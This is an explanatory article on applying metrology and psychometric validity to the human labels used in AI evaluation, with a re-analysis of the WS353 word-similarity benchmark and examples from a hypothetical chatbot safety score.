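# Measurement science applied to human labels in AI evaluation: validity, reliability and uncertainty

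## Measurement terms and how people are used to evaluate AI systems

Developers and researchers evaluate many AI systems by asking paid crowd workers, volunteers or experts to judge the systems' output or label the material used to test them, then turning those judgements into a score. Metrology, the science of measurement, and psychometrics, the part of psychology concerned with measuring abilities and attitudes, both offer ways to assess how far that score can be trusted.

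A hypothetical company wants to know how often its chatbot answers safely. It collects 200 replies and has five raters mark each reply safe or unsafe. Each reply is an item and each rater's verdict on it is a label, which gives N = 200 items, K = 5 labels per item and 1,000 labels in all. Of the 200 replies, 184 receive a majority of safe labels, and the company announces that its chatbot is 92 per cent safe.

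### From a concept to a score

The score of 92 per cent depends on several decisions as well as on the chatbot. "Safe" could mean that a reply contains no dangerous instructions, that it would harm nobody likely to read it, or that it breaks none of the company's rules. Written instructions, usually with examples, explain to raters how to apply one of these meanings. An interface then shows them the reply, with or without the question that prompted it. The raters' backgrounds and attention also affect their labels. One rule combines the five labels for each reply into a single verdict, and another turns the 200 verdicts into a percentage. A change in any of these can change the score even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, if the company had failed every reply that received at least one "unsafe" vote, the same 1,000 labels might have given 80 per cent.

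Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treat the items, instructions, interface, raters and scoring rule together as a single measuring device, a crowd-powered instrument. On their account, changing the guidelines creates a new instrument, and so does changing the order in which raters see the items, if one item affects how they judge the next. They also note that a thermometer relies on a known physical effect, whereas most crowd-powered instruments rely on little more than the intuition that people can do tasks that need intelligence.

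### The vocabulary, on a kitchen scale

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), usually called the VIM, defines the terms used in metrology. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) is one of eight bodies that maintain the VIM through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its companion, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), known as the GUM, gives general rules for evaluating and expressing uncertainty.

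Suppose a cook weighs a bag of flour five times and reads 501, 503, 502, 500 and 504 grams. The measurand, which the VIM defines as the "quantity intended to be measured", is the mass of the bag. Each number on the display is an indication. The standard deviation of the readings, about 1.6 grams, expresses the scale's precision, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Because the cook, the scale and the kitchen stayed the same over a few minutes, this kind of precision is called repeatability. If a neighbour weighs the bag next month on a different scale, the spread across both sets of readings describes reproducibility, and anyone who reports it should list which conditions changed and which did not. Resolution is the smallest difference the scale can detect, so a scale that displays whole grams will not reveal a missing half gram.

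Now the cook puts a certified 500-gram weight on the scale and finds that it reads 502 on average, so the scale has a bias of two grams. Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next and shrinks as the cook averages more readings. Systematic error stays the same, so with more weighings the flour's average would settle on a value that is two grams too high. Calibrating the scale against the certified weight lets the cook correct for the bias, which brings the flour's average of 502 down to 500.

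The GUM's method then attaches an uncertainty to that 500, which describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. It sorts the contributions to this uncertainty by how people evaluate them. Type A contributions come from statistics on repeated readings. Here, that is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, 1.58/√5, or about 0.71 grams. Type B contributions come from anything else, such as a calibration certificate, which might give 0.50 grams for the correction. Independent contributions combine by adding their variances, which gives √(0.71² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.87 grams. Multiplying this by a coverage factor, commonly 2, gives the half-width of an interval meant to contain the value with a stated probability, so the cook can report 500 ± 1.7 grams.

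The wording of the definition is still in dispute. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its working groups considered redefining uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two thirds of about 450 respondents at a July 2025 webinar liked the idea, and half also wanted more justification. The group drafting the next VIM kept the old definition.

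Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, collected seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, made over as long as thirty years and ranging from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of the drop in weight followed a conservation treatment in 1991 that changed the ring itself, when staff removed dirt with a scalpel and put the ring in acid. In 2021, a pocket scale gave 87.47 and 87.37 grams, and a bench scale gave 88.1 twice. Each scale had excellent repeatability, but the two differed by more than half a gram, which weighing the ring on only one of them would not have revealed.

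### The same vocabulary, applied to labels

For the chatbot, the measurand is the share of replies that are safe, but the company must specify whether that means these 200 replies or everything the chatbot would write to its users. The majority verdict on each reply is an indication, and so is the 92 per cent score at the next level. One changed verdict moves the score by half a point, but the resolution is coarser than that, because verdicts near the borderline would flip if other raters had judged them. If a new set of raters arrived at 89 per cent next month, the company would learn something about reproducibility. Raters who fail every reply that mentions medicine introduce a bias that collecting more labels from them would not reduce. Safety has no equivalent of the certified weights used to find bias in a scale. Expert labels can serve as a reference, but experts also make mistakes.

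Repeatability is harder to apply to crowd labelling. Welty and colleagues summarise it by the agreement between different raters on the same items. But the repeatability conditions in OIML's vocabulary (the VIM) include the same operators, and five raters seem to count as five operators. Researchers can treat the whole pool of raters as the operator, which the VIM allows if they specify the conditions. On the stricter reading, one rater judges the same reply again after a short interval, but may remember the first answer. The two designs detect different errors, so it is safer to call the first inter-rater agreement and the second test-retest reliability.

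Marking a reply "safe" is arguably not measurement, because the VIM excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. The VIM does include counting, so the percentage of safe replies qualifies. Ratings on a scale of one to five are ordinal quantities, and the VIM's own examples of these include abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. Such values have an order, but the differences between them have no physical meaning, so anyone who averages ratings is assuming that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote in April 2026, keeps ordinal quantities within measurement and adds a chapter on nominal properties. It calls the process of classifying nominal properties "examination", which is close to what the five raters do, and gives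 that process its own uncertainty.

### One true value, or many

The error approach in metrology assumes that a quantity has a single true value, which is unknowable in practice. A cook weighing flour, for example, assumes that the flour has one mass and tries to get near it. The approach divides the difference between the measured value and the true value into a random part and a systematic part.

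The uncertainty approach starts from the fact that no definition of a measurand is complete. For example, the length of a steel rod depends on its temperature. A definition that leaves out the temperature is consistent with a range of lengths, and specifying 20 °C narrows that range but doesn't reduce it to a single length. A measurand therefore has a set of true values consistent with its definition, and measurement can at best assign it an interval of reasonable values. Definitional uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains because the definition is incomplete, and no measurement of that measurand can have a smaller uncertainty. OIML's vocabulary describes both approaches without recommending either.

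The choice hardly matters for flour, but it may matter more than anything else for "safe". Suppose eight of the 184 replies that passed give the correct dose of a common painkiller. If "safe" means harmless to a competent adult, those eight pass and the score is 92 per cent; if it means harmless to anyone likely to read the reply, they fail and the score is 88. Both scores are consistent with the word in the company's announcement. Another thousand labels would reduce the random error but not the four-point gap. Sharper instructions would shrink the gap, but they would also change what the company is measuring and make last year's score hard to compare with this year's. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes similar changes in older fields. European regulators widened the "crashworthiness" of cars to include the safety of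 pedestrians and cyclists, and disagreements between early thermometers led people to refine the instruments and the idea of temperature together.

The GUM assumes that definitional uncertainty is negligible and that the measurand has an essentially unique value, so its calculations apply only partly to labels. They can account for variation due to which replies and raters the company happened to sample, but an error bar based on that variation alone would leave out the four points.

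The same issue arises with "accuracy", which AI researchers commonly use for the percentage of cases in which a system matches the majority label. Welty and colleagues call this metrologically invalid. In the VIM, accuracy means closeness to a true value and is not expressed as a number, and a majority vote is not a true value. The ISO/IEC draft reduces the conflict by defining accuracy and error relative to reference values, of which true values are one kind. Under that definition, 95 per cent "accuracy" legitimately describes how closely a system matches a set of reference labels, but it does not show whether those labels are sound.

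### Reliability and validity

Psychometricians have never had a physical standard, such as a certified weight, to measure against. As Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, they infer traits such as intelligence or extraversion from test answers and behaviour, and much of what people want to know about AI systems must be measured just as indirectly. The two central terms in psychometrics are reliability and validity.

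Reliability is consistency. Classical test theory makes it exact, as the share of observed variance that reflects real differences between the things measured:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability is related to precision but is not the same. For example, a scale whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 grams has a reliability of 2500/2504, or 0.998, when it weighs bags of flour whose masses have a standard deviation of 50 grams. Its reliability falls to 4/8, or 0.5, when it weighs biscuits from one tray whose masses have a standard deviation of only 2 grams. The scale is equally precise in both cases. Similarly, careful raters can look unreliable when they rate a chatbot whose replies hardly differ in safety.

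Validity is the degree to which labels capture the intended concept. Welty and colleagues borrow the idea from psychometrics because they find no equivalent in metrology, where the definition of the measurand usually specifies the concept before anything is measured.

A scale that always reads exactly two grams high has perfect precision and a bias of two grams. Its reliability is also perfect, because adding a constant to every reading doesn't change the differences between bags of flour. A cook who only wants to know which bag is heavier can ignore the bias. Subtracting two grams from each reading corrects the scale's measurements of mass, but it would not make them a valid measure of how fresh the flour is.

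The raters who fail every mention of medicine agree with one another completely, so any coefficient of agreement will be high. If two chatbots mention medicine equally often, their ranking may still be correct. If one is used by a pharmacy and mentions medicine more often, the ranking may be wrong because the bias affects that chatbot more. High agreement therefore doesn't establish validity. Low agreement is a warning, since labels that are mostly noise don't measure anything, but it can also mean that raters interpret the concept in different, defensible ways.

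### Ways of using a crowd as an instrument

The imaginary company used direct grading, in which raters read what the system wrote and assign it a category or a rating on a scale. Every new system needs new labels. If different raters grade different systems, one system can appear better just because its raters were more lenient.

With a labelled test set, raters label inputs, for example by naming the objects in a photograph or answering a question, and never see the system being evaluated. Their labels become the answer key for any number of systems. This is the most common arrangement in AI, according to Welty and colleagues. The key can be reused easily, and every system is scored against the same one, errors included. Some of those errors cancel when two systems are compared, though a system that has learned the raters' habits will score higher because of them. Researchers also use as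 answer keys bodies of knowledge that volunteers assembled for another purpose, such as Wikipedia or the database Wikidata, without knowing much about their properties as measuring instruments.

In a pairwise preference vote, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so raters don't have to agree on what a score of "4" means. But each vote records only which answer the rater preferred, so a chatbot can win most of its comparisons even when both answers are poor.

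Surveys, polls and tests are the oldest crowd instruments, and organisations such as Gallup and the College Board study theirs carefully. These instruments were built to measure people, but AI developers use them indirectly to evaluate systems, by asking users whether a product is useful or by giving a system a reading-comprehension exam written for humans. In an A/B test, a company splits its users into two groups, gives each a different version and compares their behaviour rather than their opinions. Such tests get their statistical power from large numbers of users, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If people stay on a page longer because it confuses them, adding more users will not make time on the page a valid measure of quality.

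### Where the approach came from

Before crowd work, language researchers relied on trained linguists for labels. The linguists checked how far their independent labels agreed and revised their guidelines, without claiming that their standard was perfect. In 2008 Snow and colleagues showed that crowd workers could produce labels similar to the linguists' own, and many more researchers could then obtain large labelled datasets. Welty and colleagues argue that early adopters made a mistake by treating the expert labels as the truth that crowds had to match, because this assumed that expert labelling, the previous measuring instrument, had been perfect. Datasets then became benchmarks because they were the first of their kind or the largest, and few people questioned a benchmark's quality once it was widely used.

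In 2019, three researchers at Google Research proposed holding benchmarks to the same standard as other measuring instruments. An engineer who reports a length also reports the precision and resolution of the device, but AI researchers routinely declared one system better than another without checking whether the dataset could detect a difference of that size. The three researchers tried the idea on a well-known word-similarity benchmark.

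The call now has official backing in the United States, where the government's AI Action Plan charges the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with leading the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid, and that some results appear without error bars. It mostly lists open questions, including how to establish that a test captures its concept, how to identify and quantify the sources of uncertainty, and how to compare models when results conflict. It does not yet prescribe a method. Metrologists have also begun to address AI. The working group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November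 2025, which concluded, according to the JCGM minutes, that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology.

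## A word-similarity benchmark tested as a measuring instrument

Welty and colleagues chose the benchmark WS353, a list of 353 pairs of English words with human ratings of how similar the words in each pair are. Lev Finkelstein and six colleagues released it in 2002, and researchers use it to test programs that estimate how close two words are in meaning. By 2019, more than 1,500 papers had cited it. WS353 suited a trial of metrological methods because the task is simple and its creators had published the instructions and every individual rating.

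### Procedure, principle and measurand

A measurement procedure is a description detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the measurement. Welty and colleagues wrote one for WS353 after the fact. They described 13 raters as judging all 353 pairs and 16 as judging only 200. But according to the original documentation, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002), 13 raters judged 153 pairs, 16 raters judged the other 200, and the full list combines the two sets.

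This affects the ranking, because raters use a scale in different ways. *Restore word pair similarity files* (Reichelt, 2024) reposted the raw scores, in which one rater gave "car, automobile" a 5 and seven of the other twelve gave it a 10. A strict rater who judges every pair lowers all the means together, so their order doesn't change. But if the group of 13 was stricter overall than the group of 16, the means for its 153 pairs are too low relative to those for the other 200. The groups had no pair in common that could reveal this.

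The principle of measurement is the phenomenon that makes an instrument work, and for WS353 it is a few intuitions. The creators drew pairs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with general terms above specific ones. They started from a word and moved some steps up, then the same number down. They expected words further apart to be less similar. They also added some pairs at random. They expected a large group of raters to average out the task's subjectivity. They also expected a scale running to 10 to capture fine distinctions, such as that between "money, dollar" (8.42) and "money, laundering" (5.65). Welty and colleagues object that the creators did not consider priming. A rater who has just seen "professor, botanist" may judge "professor, cucumber" differently from one who has just seen "money, laundering".

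The measurand is also less clear than the benchmark's name suggests. The instructions asked for relatedness, from 0 for "totally unrelated words" to 10 for "very much related or identical words". The raters gave "closet, clothes" 8.00, which makes sense for relatedness but not for similarity. The instructions also told raters to treat antonyms as similar, yet the 13 ratings for "smart, stupid" run from 0 to 9. Some of the spread in WS353 is therefore probably definitional uncertainty. In *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, Kliegr and Zamazal (2018) had the same word pairs rated again under the original guidelines and under new ones, in effect creating new instruments.

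### Indication and true value

WS353 gives indications at two levels. For a word pair, the indication is the mean of its 13 or 16 ratings. For an AI system, it is usually Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. To calculate it, a researcher ranks all the pairs by mean human rating and again by the system's scores, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The data set does not specify which statistic to use, and Welty and colleagues presume that researchers settled on ranks because systems often produce scores on a completely different scale from the human means.

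Only one pair, "tiger, tiger", has an obvious true value. The creators included it as a check, and all 13 raters scored it 10. Even the lowest-scoring pair, "king, cabbage", at 0.23, is debatable, because readers of Lewis Carroll, whose Walrus talks "of cabbages and kings", may consider the words closely related. With no true values to compare against, Welty and colleagues concentrated on how much the ratings vary.

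### Precision

They summarised agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. WS353 has an alpha of 0.59, just below the 0.6 that linguists commonly require for publishable data. Rewriting the guidelines might raise alpha, but Welty and colleagues warn that too much tuning can hide causes of disagreement that researchers ought to see.

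A single coefficient also doesn't show that agreement varies widely between pairs, so they calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each pair. These average 1.7 points, and about two thirds lie between 1.16 and 2.24. The largest is for "precedent, example", which one rater scored 10 and two scored 1. Pairs with means near 0 or 10 must have a small spread, because ratings cannot go past the ends of the scale. Raters could all have agreed on a middling score for other pairs, but they generally did not.

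Welty and colleagues call WS353 a low-precision instrument. By their analysis, 95 per cent of the pairs are statistically equivalent to the nearest 10 per cent of their neighbours in the ranking, "making the rank nearly meaningless". They conclude that any advantage one system has over another on WS353 is accidental.

That conclusion goes too far, because the figure of 1.7 describes one rater's judgement, whereas researchers compare systems with the mean of at least 13. The standard error of a mean of 13 is about 1.7/√13, or 0.47 points. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, calculated a reliability of 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the mean of 13. Even if a pair is indistinguishable from its 35 nearest neighbours, its position relative to more than 300 others is still fairly secure, and swapping close neighbours changes a rank correlation very little.

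Alpha, which Welty and colleagues treat as a measure of repeatability, does not measure test-retest reliability. The only test-retest evidence in WS353 comes from the pair "money, cash", which appears twice in the list of 153. Ten of the 13 raters gave it the same score both times, two changed their score by one point, and one went from 8 to 5. This is encouraging, but the words are near-synonyms and the raters may have remembered their first answers. *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish counterpart, has a better design, with 69 duplicate pairs for each rater.

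### Reproducibility

To test reproducibility, Welty and colleagues collected the ratings again on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They kept the original guidelines and again collected 13 ratings per pair, but from a pool of 50 raters, who judged about 92 pairs each on average. Because each rater judged only some of the pairs, a strict rater lowers only some of the mean ratings and so disturbs their order. The new ratings also came from different people on a different platform, nearly twenty years after the originals.

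The new means had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones. The average standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 2.06, and the new raters mostly disagreed on different pairs than the original raters had, with a correlation of only 0.26 between the two sets of standard deviations. Alpha was again 0.59 despite the larger spread, because it compares disagreement within pairs with the total variation in the ratings, which had also grown. A second re-run gave an alpha of 0.52. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, later calculated slightly lower values for the two re-runs, 0.57 and 0.50.

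Many of the pairs that changed most contain names, which Welty and colleagues attribute to the passage of time. The largest change in a mean was for "Arafat, peace", which fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004. For "Maradona, football", the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, which is consistent with some raters recognising the footballer's name and others not. "Harvard, Yale" was the only pair of names among the 50 pairs that changed least. Some pairs of ordinary words barely changed, such as "situation, conclusion", which went from 4.81 to 4.80.

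Time is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two Arafat means, although the re-run changed too many conditions at once to isolate its effect. If time is the explanation, both means could be correct, because the association between the words weakened, much as the British Museum's neck ring lost mass when conservators cleaned it. The benchmark's value of 6.73 would then be out of date rather than imprecise.

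Random differences between raters probably do not account for the whole gap between 0.87 and 1. Wong and Paritosh compared the 13-rater means of the two re-runs and found a reliability of 0.94. They used alpha rather than a rank correlation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the two recent crowds seem to have agreed with each other better than the first agreed with the original raters. Changed conditions seem to have shifted some of the means in ways that adding raters on either occasion would not have corrected.

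### Resolution

Resolution is hard to measure without true values. A metrologist can test a scale by adding a small known weight and checking whether the display changes, but nobody can make two words more similar by a known amount. Welty and colleagues therefore built a second crowdsourced instrument to test the first. They showed raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair contained the more similar words, with "equally similar" as a third option. They collected 13 votes on each of 200 comparisons, chosen to spread evenly over the range of differences between WS353 means.

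The word pairs "computer, keyboard" and "planet, sun" have WS353 means 0.4 apart, and 80 per cent of the raters called the two pairs equally similar. The means of "baseball, season" and "media, gain" are 3.09 apart, and 92 per cent chose "baseball, season", the pair with the higher mean, as more similar. The researchers then checked how often the vote matched the order of the means, counting only comparisons in which the means differed by at least a chosen threshold. The two agreed about 75 per cent of the time with no threshold and 95 per cent of the time at a threshold of 1.8 points, which the researchers took as the resolution of WS353. The first re-run had almost the same resolution, 1.85, despite its larger standard deviations.

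The standard errors offer a rough check on this result. If each mean has a standard error of 0.47 and the errors are independent, the difference between two means has a standard error of 0.67, so differences above about 1.3 points are unlikely to be due to random error alone. The experiment gave a somewhat larger value, 1.8, but its criterion was more demanding because raters had to see the difference when they compared the pairs directly. The value depends on that criterion, on the choice of 95 per cent and on the option of declaring a tie. It is a useful estimate of how far apart two pairs must be before people reliably notice the difference, but it is less of a fixed property of the instrument than the smallest digit on a scale's display is.

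By this standard, WS353 can distinguish the two word pairs in more than half of all comparisons, even though a resolution of 1.8 on a scale of 0 to 10 sounds crude. Of the 61,425 differences between pairs that Welty and colleagues calculated, 33,359 (54 per cent) are above 1.8. The pairs it cannot distinguish are those with the closest scores.

### Four published systems

Welty and colleagues next asked what these properties mean for systems that researchers had already ranked with WS353. They obtained the predictions of four systems from *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (Halawi, Dror and colleagues, 2012). ESA compares words using bodies of human knowledge such as Wikipedia, and TSA extends ESA with patterns in how often words appear over time, for example in a century of newspaper articles. CLEAR, which the 2012 paper introduced, learns from words that occur near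 each other and moves its representations of known synonyms closer together. CLEAR+TSA combines the scores of those two systems.

The table gives each system's rank correlation with the original means, its average correlation with individual raters, and its correlation with the means from each re-run.

| System | Original means | Individual raters: mean (standard deviation) | First re-run | Second re-run |
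|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 (0.108) | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 (0.114) | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 (0.127) | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 (0.125) | 0.748 | 0.670 |

The correlations with individual raters are lower because a single person's ratings are noisier than a mean. They also vary widely by rater, with ESA's ranging from 0.263 to 0.632. Welty and colleagues ran a t-test on each of the six possible pairs of systems to check whether their average correlations differed by more than this variation would produce by chance. The p-values ranged from 0.19, for CLEAR+TSA against ESA, to 0.72, for CLEAR+TSA against CLEAR. None was near the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers concluded that WS353 is too imprecise to tell the four systems apart. Paritosh (2019) draws the same conclusion in the abstract of a conference version,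 *A Metrological Framework for Evaluating Crowd-powered Instruments*, writing that the differences "cannot be measured with this instrument".

Welty and colleagues also tried to account for resolution. They calculated the difference in mean human score between every two word pairs, did the same for each system's scores, and correlated the two sets of differences instead of ranking the pairs. Then they applied a threshold to remove differences too small for WS353 to resolve. They expected the systems to look more alike as the threshold rose, but this did not happen. CLEAR led ESA by 0.742 to 0.506 with no threshold and by 0.816 to 0.553 at a threshold of 1.8. CLEAR also overtook CLEAR+TSA, and they treat this as further evidence that WS353 cannot rank these systems.

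### Does the conclusion hold?

The t-tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The published t-values match those from an unpaired test with 13 raters on each side to within 0.02. An unpaired test assumes that a different group of raters judged each system, but the same raters judged all four. A rater with unusual opinions lowers every system's correlation, and the lowest and highest correlations are indeed similar across the four systems. A paired test would cancel much of this shared variation by using the difference between two systems' correlations for each rater.

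The published averages and standard deviations are not enough to run the paired test, but we can use them to calculate how strongly two systems' per-rater scores would have to correlate for the difference between the systems to become significant at the 5 per cent level. For CLEAR+TSA against ESA, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63, which seems likely when both are scored against the same raters. For CLEAR against TSA, it would have to exceed 0.95.

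It is also not certain who the 13 raters were. Gabrilovich warns that rater 1 in the set of 153 pairs may not be the same person as rater 1 in the set of 200. If Welty and colleagues calculated each correlation over the full list, some of their "raters" may combine two people's scores, and three of the 16 raters are missing.

A non-significant result does not prove that two systems are equal, even when the test is correctly chosen. Given the variation in the table, the gap between two systems' average correlations must be about 0.10 to be significant in an unpaired test, and the gap between the best and worst systems is 0.064. The 95 per cent interval for that gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.16, which is compatible with either no difference or a large one.

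The re-runs are more informative. The four systems finished in the same order on each re-run as on the original. Four equally good systems can finish in 24 orders, so if the original order had come from rater noise alone, each re-run would have had roughly a 1 in 24 chance of repeating it. Every system scored much lower on the re-runs, and the best system on the second re-run (0.670) scored below the worst on the original (0.739). Welty and colleagues suggest that this casts some doubt on the ranking, but it would do so only if somebody compared scores from different versions.

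The gaps between systems are also more stable than the scores. CLEAR+TSA beats ESA by 0.102 on the original ratings and by 0.105 and 0.107 on the re-runs, which used different raters. Its lead over CLEAR is 0.031, then 0.033 and 0.028. CLEAR's lead over TSA, however, shrinks from 0.026 to 0.009 and 0.007.

The resolution experiment does not undermine this. Removing the differences that WS353 cannot resolve slightly widened the gap between CLEAR and ESA, which is hard to explain if those differences had caused the gap. CLEAR had overtaken CLEAR+TSA before any differences were removed, so the reversal must have come from changing the scoring rule from ranks to the sizes of differences. By Welty and colleagues' own definition, changing the scoring rule creates a new instrument. They describe the results as statistically powerful because there are so many differences, but all 61,425 come from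 only 351 word pairs and are far from independent.

The re-runs measured variation between raters, but they used the same word pairs, and a different selection of words might have favoured different systems. Halawi and colleagues had tested for that in 2012, treating the 353 pairs as a sample and the mean ratings as exact. They reported CLEAR's lead over ESA as significant at the 0.0001 level and did not mark its lead over TSA as significant. The first claim looks overstated, since their formula gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 if the two correlations are independent. The correlations are not independent, because both systems were tested on the same words. Shalaby and Zadrozny applied a test that allows for this in *Mined Semantic Analysis* (2015) and found no significant difference on WS353 between systems scoring 0.77 and 0.76. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*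 (2017) reports a p-value of 0.00002 for a larger gap, between the widely used methods Word2Vec (0.736) and GloVe (0.629).

WS353 can therefore detect some differences between systems, especially those of about 0.1, but a lead of 0.01 means little without further evidence. Welty and colleagues were right that researchers seldom checked. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) had already criticised the field for consistently leaving out significance tests. The Association for Computational Linguistics hosts a ranking of published results, *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, in which the top five systems score 0.795, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.828, with no error bars.

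## Validity: whether labels capture the intended concept

The WS353 raters were told to judge relatedness, but researchers have used their ratings to test how well programs measure similarity. Validity concerns such gaps between what raters judge and what people who use the labels want to know.

### From a broad idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "harmful". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials used to apply the definition, such as guidelines, raters and a rule for combining labels. The measurements are the values these instruments produce for each reply.

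Suppose the chatbot company wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful replies. The background concept covers injury, bad advice, help with crime, insults and much else. One employee proposes a content definition, under which a reply is harmful if it contains information that would help someone injure another person. A colleague prefers an outcome definition, under which a reply is harmful if acting on it would probably leave the person who asked worse off.

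The two definitions need different instruments. Raters can apply the content definition by checking the reply alone against a list of weapons and poisons. To apply the outcome definition, they also need to see the question, and they may need medical or legal knowledge. The two definitions can also give the same reply different labels. Explaining to a novelist how a poison works is harmful only under the content definition, while telling a man with chest pain to sleep on it is harmful only under the outcome definition.

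Suppose 6 of 200 replies are harmful under both definitions, 4 only under the content definition and 14 only under the outcome definition. The chatbot's rate of harmful replies is 5 per cent by content and 10 per cent by outcome, even if no rater makes a mistake. If the company announces a rate without saying which definition it used, the five-percentage-point gap is definitional uncertainty, as with the two readings of "safe".

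Publishing the outcome definition would remove most of this uncertainty, but a reader who cares about weapons could still object that the company had measured the wrong thing. Wallach and colleagues call this a conceptual debate, as distinct from an operational debate about whether an instrument properly implements its definition. They argue that separating the two lets users, policymakers and members of affected groups contest a definition without understanding the instrument's technical details.

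AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both define stereotypes only broadly, so crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Even a seemingly factual question, such as whether a system has copied its training data, requires decisions about how long a matching passage must be and whether a translation counts.

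### Evidence for validity

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* adopts psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition, under which an instrument is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the measurements. Labels alone don't show what caused them, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) defines seven kinds and stresses that validity is always a matter of degree. The table applies six of them to labels for harmful replies. The seventh, hypothesis validity, concerns whether measurements support what researchers already believe about the concept, and some traditions merge it with predictive validity.

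| Kind of validity | Question | A check the team can run | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | A colleague reads 50 labelled replies | Polite refusals carry the label "harmful" |
| Content | Do the definition and guidelines cover the whole concept, and only that? | Doctors, security specialists and users review them | The guidelines leave out self-harm |
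| Convergent | Do the labels match an already validated measure of the same concept? | The team compares them with labels from a validated instrument | The two sets barely correlate |
| Discriminant | Do the labels differ from measures of other concepts? | The team correlates them with ratings of rudeness | Rude but harmless replies get the label as often as dangerous ones |
| Predictive | Do the labels predict related events outside the instrument? | The team compares them with later complaints | "Harmful" replies draw no more complaints than others |
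| Consequential | What happens when people act on the labels? | The team reviews what the company blocks because of them | The chatbot stops answering victims of abuse who ask for advice |

Labelling teams use these checks unevenly. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. Eight of the ten had looked through a sample to see whether the labels seemed right, but they did so informally and the teams did not publish the results. None reported checking discriminant validity. Other researchers have shown why this check matters by training models that could identify which crowd worker had written an example in widely used tests of language understanding. The examples evidently reflected their writers as well as the skill being tested.

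A lack of content validity can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the early Web Track of TREC, a series of shared evaluations for search systems. Several teams tested whether links between pages improved search and concluded that they did not help and probably made it worse. Links are extremely useful for web search, but the track's tasks and relevance criteria did not resemble what people do on the web.

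Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same concept, is easy to overrate. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues argue that it does not show which of two evaluations is wrong. Labelling teams often cannot make the comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets labelled for negation in which a third had no guidelines, so nobody could establish whether the datasets measured the same thing.

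Predictive checks can expose a bad proxy. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that selects American patients for extra care, using the cost of their care as a measure of need. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health because they had not had the same access to care, so the software could predict costs accurately and still measure need poorly.

### Why agreement is not enough

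Many labelling teams rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that raters can agree and still be wrong, but felt they needed a high agreement coefficient for outsiders to accept their data.

Raters can agree on a wrong answer because they all misread the guidelines in the same way. If the guidelines for harmful replies give only examples involving weapons, all five raters may pass the reply about chest pain. Raters may also take the same shortcut, since checking a medical claim might take ten minutes and noticing that a reply sounds confident takes seconds. If all five judge accuracy by tone, they can agree perfectly even though their labels measure tone instead of accuracy.

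Efforts to raise agreement can reduce validity. One team in the interviews was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and could not decide how to count a remark that interruptions had split into several parts. It labelled longer stretches of text instead, expecting this to improve agreement. But a stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee acknowledged that repetition affects listeners.

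*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) associates validity with systematic error and reliability with random error. This approximation is helpful, but it can hide problems with the definition. Raters who apply the content definition of harm perfectly make no systematic errors, but their labels are still invalid for a company that wants to know about outcomes.

### Confident tone, length and layout

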